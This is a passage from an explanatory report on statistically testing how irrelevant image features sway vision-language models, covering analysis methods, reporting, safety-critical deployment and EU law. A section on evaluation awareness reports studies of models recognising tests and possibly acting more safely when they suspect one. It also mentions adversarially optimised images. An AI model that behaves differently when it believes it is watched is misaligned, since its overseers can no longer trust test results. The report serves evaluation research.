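Here *x* is 1 for a red mat and 0 for a green one, and β₁ is the typical influence of red. sⱼ is how much more readily the model sends photo *j* for review than it sends a typical photo, and tⱼ is how much more the colour matters for that photo than for a typical one. The analysis estimates how widely *s* and *t* vary between photos and allows for this variation in the uncertainty of β₁.

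Leaving out *t* means assuming the colour has the same effect on every photo. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* found in simulations that this kind of omission could raise the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to between 20% and 50%.

Opposed primes need a slightly different model, because the kind images and the selfish ones are different pictures. Each image gets its own term in the model, and images in one category may vary more than those in the other. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* (He and Lee, 2022) simulated experiments of this type with 25 participants and no true effect. Averaging over the items first, as psychologists often do, gave false positives 11–21% of the time. Multilevel models gave them 5–8% of the time, whether or not they allowed the two categories to vary by different amounts.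 Allowing different amounts mainly made real effects easier to detect when the variation did differ.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two AI models answering the same questions, and shows that the ordinary paired test is a special case of it. The simple average is therefore enough for one feature and one AI model. But no analysis can make up for a missing level. Ong used one game, so we can't tell from his data how much the influence of selfish images would vary between games.

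### Testing many features at once

A suite that tests many features will show some apparent influences by chance. Yu and colleagues tested up to 48 variants on five pages with four agents, which makes as many as 960 comparisons, and they judged each separately at the 5% level. If appearance had no effect, about 48 of those comparisons would still have been significant.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Nine of Ong's 12 published p-values for the pictures of people and the coloured tables are below 0.05, and seven remain significant under Holm's method. The two that don't are Qwen's response to colour, which has a p-value of 0.013 against a limit of 0.01, and Gemini's response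 to the pictures of people.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, and it would keep all nine. It suits an early search for features worth studying, but Holm's method is better for supporting a claim that a particular feature influences a model. Either correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran, so *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, applies both methods to the full set.

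To conclude that none of ten features influences the decision, a tester needs all ten equivalence tests to succeed. This requires no correction for false positives. But if each test has an 80% chance of success and the tests are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 97 photos per feature in the refund example, instead of 54.

### Floors and ceilings

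To avoid extreme baselines like those in Ong's game, the retailer can run a pilot with a neutral mat and choose claims that the model approves about 20% to 80% of the time. The retailer should not use the red and green versions to choose claims, because chance differences between them could then affect which claims enter the test.

The suite should also include some clear cases, with their results reported separately. Most real claims may be clear, and a test of only borderline ones would exaggerate how many decisions the mat changes in practice.

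A behaviour that never appears in a test may still have a nonzero probability. Claude 3.5 Haiku never defected in Ong's 200 runs without an image, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would take about 2,900 independent answers for each version of the image, and more if the answers are clustered. When rates are near 0% or 100%, the results should include the change in odds as well as in percentage points.

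### When another model scores the answers

"Approve" and "review" are easy to count, but deciding whether a written refusal names the real hazard takes judgment. Hinojosa and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, so it also scored its own answers. Researchers often compare a model's scores with people's on a small sample, then rely on the model's scores if the two mostly agree.

A judge with high agreement can still produce false positives. Arawjo found that, for several common measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias towards one condition looks like a clear effect.

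He recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge finds that a model named the hazard in 60% of 400 answers. People label a random 50 of these answers, and the judge's rate for those 50 is eight percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 52%, and its confidence interval must account for having only 50 human labels. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels. A suite should draw some labels from every image condition, because a judge might score answers more leniently when they mention a detail such as a red circle.

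### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh proposes that such claims state the margin, the result of the paired test, the changes in each direction, the required sample size and the individual answers. For image influence, a report should include:

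- the exact model version and settings, and any differences from the product
- the hypothesis, the main comparison and the smallest shift that matters, with the date when the tester fixed them
- the numbers of scenarios, images, wordings and answers per image, listed separately, and the sample size that the margin required
- the results of the positive controls and reading checks
- how many images the human raters rejected, and why
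- the decision rates with no image and with a blank one, as well as for the test images
- the average shift, with an interval that treats images as the unit
- how much the shift varies between images, and how many images moved decisions each way
- every comparison run, including those without a notable result, and the method of correction
- the judge, the human labels and the correction, if a model scored the answers
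- the images, the prompts and every individual answer, so that others can repeat the analysis

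## From test results to safety-critical use

A hospital, car maker or robotics company might argue that a VLM is ready for use because it passed a test suite. Passing could mean that irrelevant features shifted its decisions by less than the agreed margin, or that it made no dangerous mistakes. The argument relies on four premises:

1. The test images represent those the system will meet in use.
2. The tested system is the one in use.
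3. The system behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. Any remaining influence is harmless.

A model that passes could still do harm if any of these premises is false.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a VLM in a delivery robot decides when it is safe to cross a road, and testers find no wrong decisions in 3,000 independent scenes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest failure rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution to

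(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.001.

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 scenes. If a fleet of these robots makes 20,000 crossings a day, the result is compatible with up to 20 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take three million scenes without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 scenes would have raised the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

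Nobody can calculate such a bound without knowing the number of cases. In a Fortune article (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omitted the number of test items for an internal hallucination benchmark.

The bound also applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose 2% of crossings happen at night in heavy rain, conditions the testers left out, and the robot fails in 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, twice the bound, even though the testers calculated the bound correctly.

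Robot developers often test in simulation, where they can stage dangerous scenes safely. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can check and document physical work, offers some support for this practice. Models that did better on simulated images also tended to do better on real photographs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63 across 22 models on each of three questions. But failure rates could still differ between simulated and real images, since the ranking would stay the same if every model failed twice as often on real photographs.

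Smaller differences between the test and the real setting can matter too. In *ENACT* (2025), which tests how well models follow actions from a robot's viewpoint, some unusual camera settings changed the accuracy of InternVL3.5-241B by more than five percentage points. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) found that models got steadily worse at identifying sensitive items as simulated scenes became more cluttered. A robot that passed its tests in a tidy home might therefore do worse in a cluttered one.

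An average is a particularly poor guide when someone can choose the image. Suppose an irrelevant feature shifts a decision by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between images. If the shifts follow a bell curve, someone who tried 1,000 images and kept the most effective one would typically get a shift of about 21 points. The product photographs that Cherep and colleagues optimised show that such searches work on real models. Someone photographing their damaged car for an insurer could run such a search, and so could a vandal putting stickers on a road sign. Hospital scans rarely come from people trying to mislead the software, so a random sample of past scans is a better guide there.

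### What current models still misread

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether current models can answer easy questions reliably. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, with details such as names, wording or visual layout varied within each family. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times. The table gives results for seven of the models.

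| Model | Single answers right | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and algorithms | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
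| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |

Refusals count as failures here, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's overall score by 4.4 points.

Gemini 4 Carbon made most of its mistakes on a small number of questions, usually ones with pictures. It therefore got all 16 answers right much more often than the 49% or so expected if its mistakes had been spread evenly across the questions. Another model, acting as judge, classed 73% of all the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Pictures accompanied 58% of the questions, which partly explains that share.

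Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for all 16 answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

These figures show how much can depend on the exact picture. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, and 11 out of 324 on the other three variants combined. A tester who had used only one of the easier variants would have rated nearly all the models reliable. The figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also don't measure image influence, because the pictures in a family are not counterfactual pairs.

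Testers can't trust their own sense of which pictures are hard, either. Across 19 types of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local details into a whole, found large gaps between people and models in both directions. On one set of 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18% and two people scored 67%, but on one type of picture the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%. A test set that looks varied and demanding to its designers may therefore leave out the images a model can't handle.

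### The tested system and the one in use

A provider can replace the model behind a service while its customers keep sending the same requests. Kelly and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because its provider had retired it and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital that had tested the older model would have started receiving answers from a model it had never tested.

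An update often improves the average, as when Claude Fable's score for all 16 answers rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. But gains on some images can hide losses on others, as they did with Singh's compressed models. A developer can avoid unannounced changes by using one fixed model version until the provider withdraws it, and should then run the whole test suite again.

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. A car that has to react in a fraction of a second may have no time for long reasoning, so a test at high reasoning effort would be little help in predicting its behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for all 16 answers fell by 18 to 20 points at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. The effect of this setting therefore seems hard to predict for an untested model.

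The wording of the prompt is also part of the system. If a clinic tidied up its prompt after testing, its diagnostic tool could behave very differently, as the results from prompts that mentioned a missing brain scan show.

Kelly and colleagues sent the models uncropped images, with no system prompt and no tools. A product might shrink the images to save money, add pages of instructions or let the model zoom in. Shrinking can lose fine details, like the stripes on the shoe, and zooming may recover them. Testing the model alone can't measure the effects of these changes, so the final test has to include the product's camera, software, prompt and tools.

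Published studies are even further from the systems now in service. The table lists the closed models in some of the experiments described earlier.

| Influence | Closed models tested |
|---|---|
| Kind and selfish pictures, coloured payoffs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Moral dilemmas shown as pictures | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Faces and recommended salaries | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
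| Circles on hazardous scenes | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Optimised photographs | Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Printed ratings on street photographs | None |
| Blank images and refusals | None |

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* tested models from the same generation, but on a different question, whether they noticed a swapped image.

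The older results don't show that current models have the same weaknesses. Larger models were much less affected by words printed on photographs, and Qwen3.8-27B showed no clear response to a blank image. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also looked fairly steady until Ong coloured the table. The older studies are most useful as a list of features to test.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asking which came from tests. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the closed models, each company's newest did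 best.

The transcripts came from chats and coding sessions, so the results don't show that models can recognise a test from a photograph. Some of their ability to recognise tests may also come from writing style. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts should have made no difference to the ratings, but it accounted for 11% of their variance.

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with photographs. The closest evidence comes from *SayDo* (2026), which gave models hazardous tasks in a simulated robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. The camera frames were not photorealistic, but the models rarely remarked on this. Either the frames seldom made them suspect a test, or they seldom wrote down that the frames were the reason.

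Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of its other episodes. Suspicion may have made it more careful. It may also have made no difference, if the most blatantly dangerous tasks both looked the most like tests and were the easiest to refuse.

Even if suspicion caused the whole gap, a test would be badly misleading only if suspicion were common. With suspicion in 19% of episodes, the test would show an unsafe rate of 36% when the rate in actual use was 39%. Suspicion also didn't always make models cautious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but still poured as instructed.

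Other evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

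A model's written reasoning can't settle this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that it mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might only show it less. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, advising readers that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that they should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

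Counterfactual image pairs give some protection when a model behaves differently on images that look like a test. Two photographs of a parcel that differ only in the colour of the mat look equally like a test. If this appearance makes the model send more claims of every kind for review, the increase will largely cancel out when the tester compares the two. But it could also make the model examine the damage more carefully, and the mat might then influence its decision less in the test than in use.

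Testers can make the test harder for the model to recognise by taking images from real use, editing one feature and submitting them through the normal product among ordinary requests. To test driving software, they can replay edited recordings through it without letting it control a vehicle. They should remove obvious signs of a test, such as a pasted figure with hard edges or a prompt that asks for only a letter as the answer. They can then ask the model, in a separate conversation, which images look like test material, as Li and colleagues did with transcripts.

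### When a small influence does harm

A small shift in scores can change many decisions if many of the scores lie near a threshold. Suppose hospital software scores chest scans for urgency from 0 to 100, and radiologists read those scoring 50 or more first. A hospital logo in the corner lowers every score by 2 points. This makes no difference to a scan that would have scored 20 or 90, but one that would have scored at least 50 and less than 52 drops out of the urgent queue. If 1% of 100,000 scans a year fall in that range, 1,000 patients a year wait longer.

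The same applies to a hazard detector's criterion. A detector with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 misses 16% of hazards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a blank image caused shifts in c with an average size of 0.42. If an irrelevant feature raised the detector's c by that much, the detector would miss 28% of hazards.

Repeated decisions can correct random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a car's software misses a pedestrian in 5% of video frames. If the misses are independent, a majority vote over five frames lowers the rate to about 0.1%. But a misleading feature, such as a poster behind the pedestrian, stays in view across frames. If such features cause all the misses, the majority vote will still be wrong 5% of the time. Both kinds of mistake are common in current models. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, on average, about half of the shortfall in models' scores for all 16 answers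 came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

Copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time. If a poster confuses a model, every car that uses the model could be at risk on the day the poster goes up, whereas a poster that confuses one human driver may not confuse others.

A backup model from another company may give less protection than it seems to, because it can fail in the same scenes as the first model. Two independent systems that each fail in 1 in 1,000 scenes would fail together in 1 in a million. If half of the scenes where one fails also make the other fail, they fail together in 1 in 2,000. The 15 of 18 models that failed the spatial question included models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A backup that works differently, such as a radar that stops the car for any large obstacle, is less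 likely to make the same mistakes as a VLM.

A developer could reply that some influences are too small to matter. Human judges are also swayed by irrelevant details and make careless mistakes. People answered only 91% of Kelly and colleagues' original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed those that people often got wrong. If the hospital's software finds urgent cases faster overall than the present system, rejecting it because of the logo would leave patients worse off. A radiologist also still reads every scan, so the logo causes a delay but not necessarily a missed diagnosis.

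This reply is right in many cases, but it depends on how many decisions change, how much harm each change does and who is harmed. An extra hour's wait for 1,000 patients may be acceptable, but an extra week probably isn't. If only one hospital prints its logo on scans, its patients face all of the delay, and an average across hospitals will understate how much it affects them.

It is also hard to show by testing that an influence is tiny. With as much variation between photos as in the refund example, showing that a shift is smaller than 0.1 percentage points would take about 134,000 photos. The developer of a safety-critical system may do better to limit what a wrong decision can do, for example by capping the force of a robot's arm, or to remove the irrelevant feature, as the hospital could do by cropping out the logo.

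### What the law requires

European robustness rules could cover unwarranted image influence, though they don't name it. The main provision is *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes in full on its website. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". They must also resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The article sets no numerical limit for accuracy or robustness.

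A photograph that someone has optimised to mislead a high-risk system would probably count as an input designed to cause a mistake. The more general rule on errors and inconsistencies would have to cover a red mat that a clerk happened to pick up. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, similarly separates adversarial changes to an input from natural ones. The Act's article on robustness names backup systems as one way to achieve it, but doesn't require a developer to check whether the backup makes the same mistakes.

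The article's start date and whether it applies directly depend on the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices that need outside assessment, which include much diagnostic software. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not also apply.

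The same regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a list of products exempt from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission has to write the Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law instead, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. Cars were already on that list, so any such requirements for cars have to come from vehicle-approval law.

Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing a system's VLM might count as such a change, which would give the developer a legal as well as a technical reason to test the new model.

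Medical and vehicle rules also have robustness provisions. EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise planned changes to a device's AI in advance, if the manufacturer sets out how it will make and test them. This addresses model updates, but the manufacturer still has to think of testing whether irrelevant image features affect the model's decisions.

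For cars, the voluntary standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers hazards that arise when no part is broken but the system's design is inadequate, for example because its software misinterprets a scene. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a circumstance that sets off such a failure. A poster that makes a car brake unnecessarily would be one, so a manufacturer could add irrelevant image features to the conditions it already searches for.

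Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness, but work on the Act's technical standards is behind schedule, according to the 2026 regulation. For now, developers who want to test for image influence have to choose the features and margins themselves.
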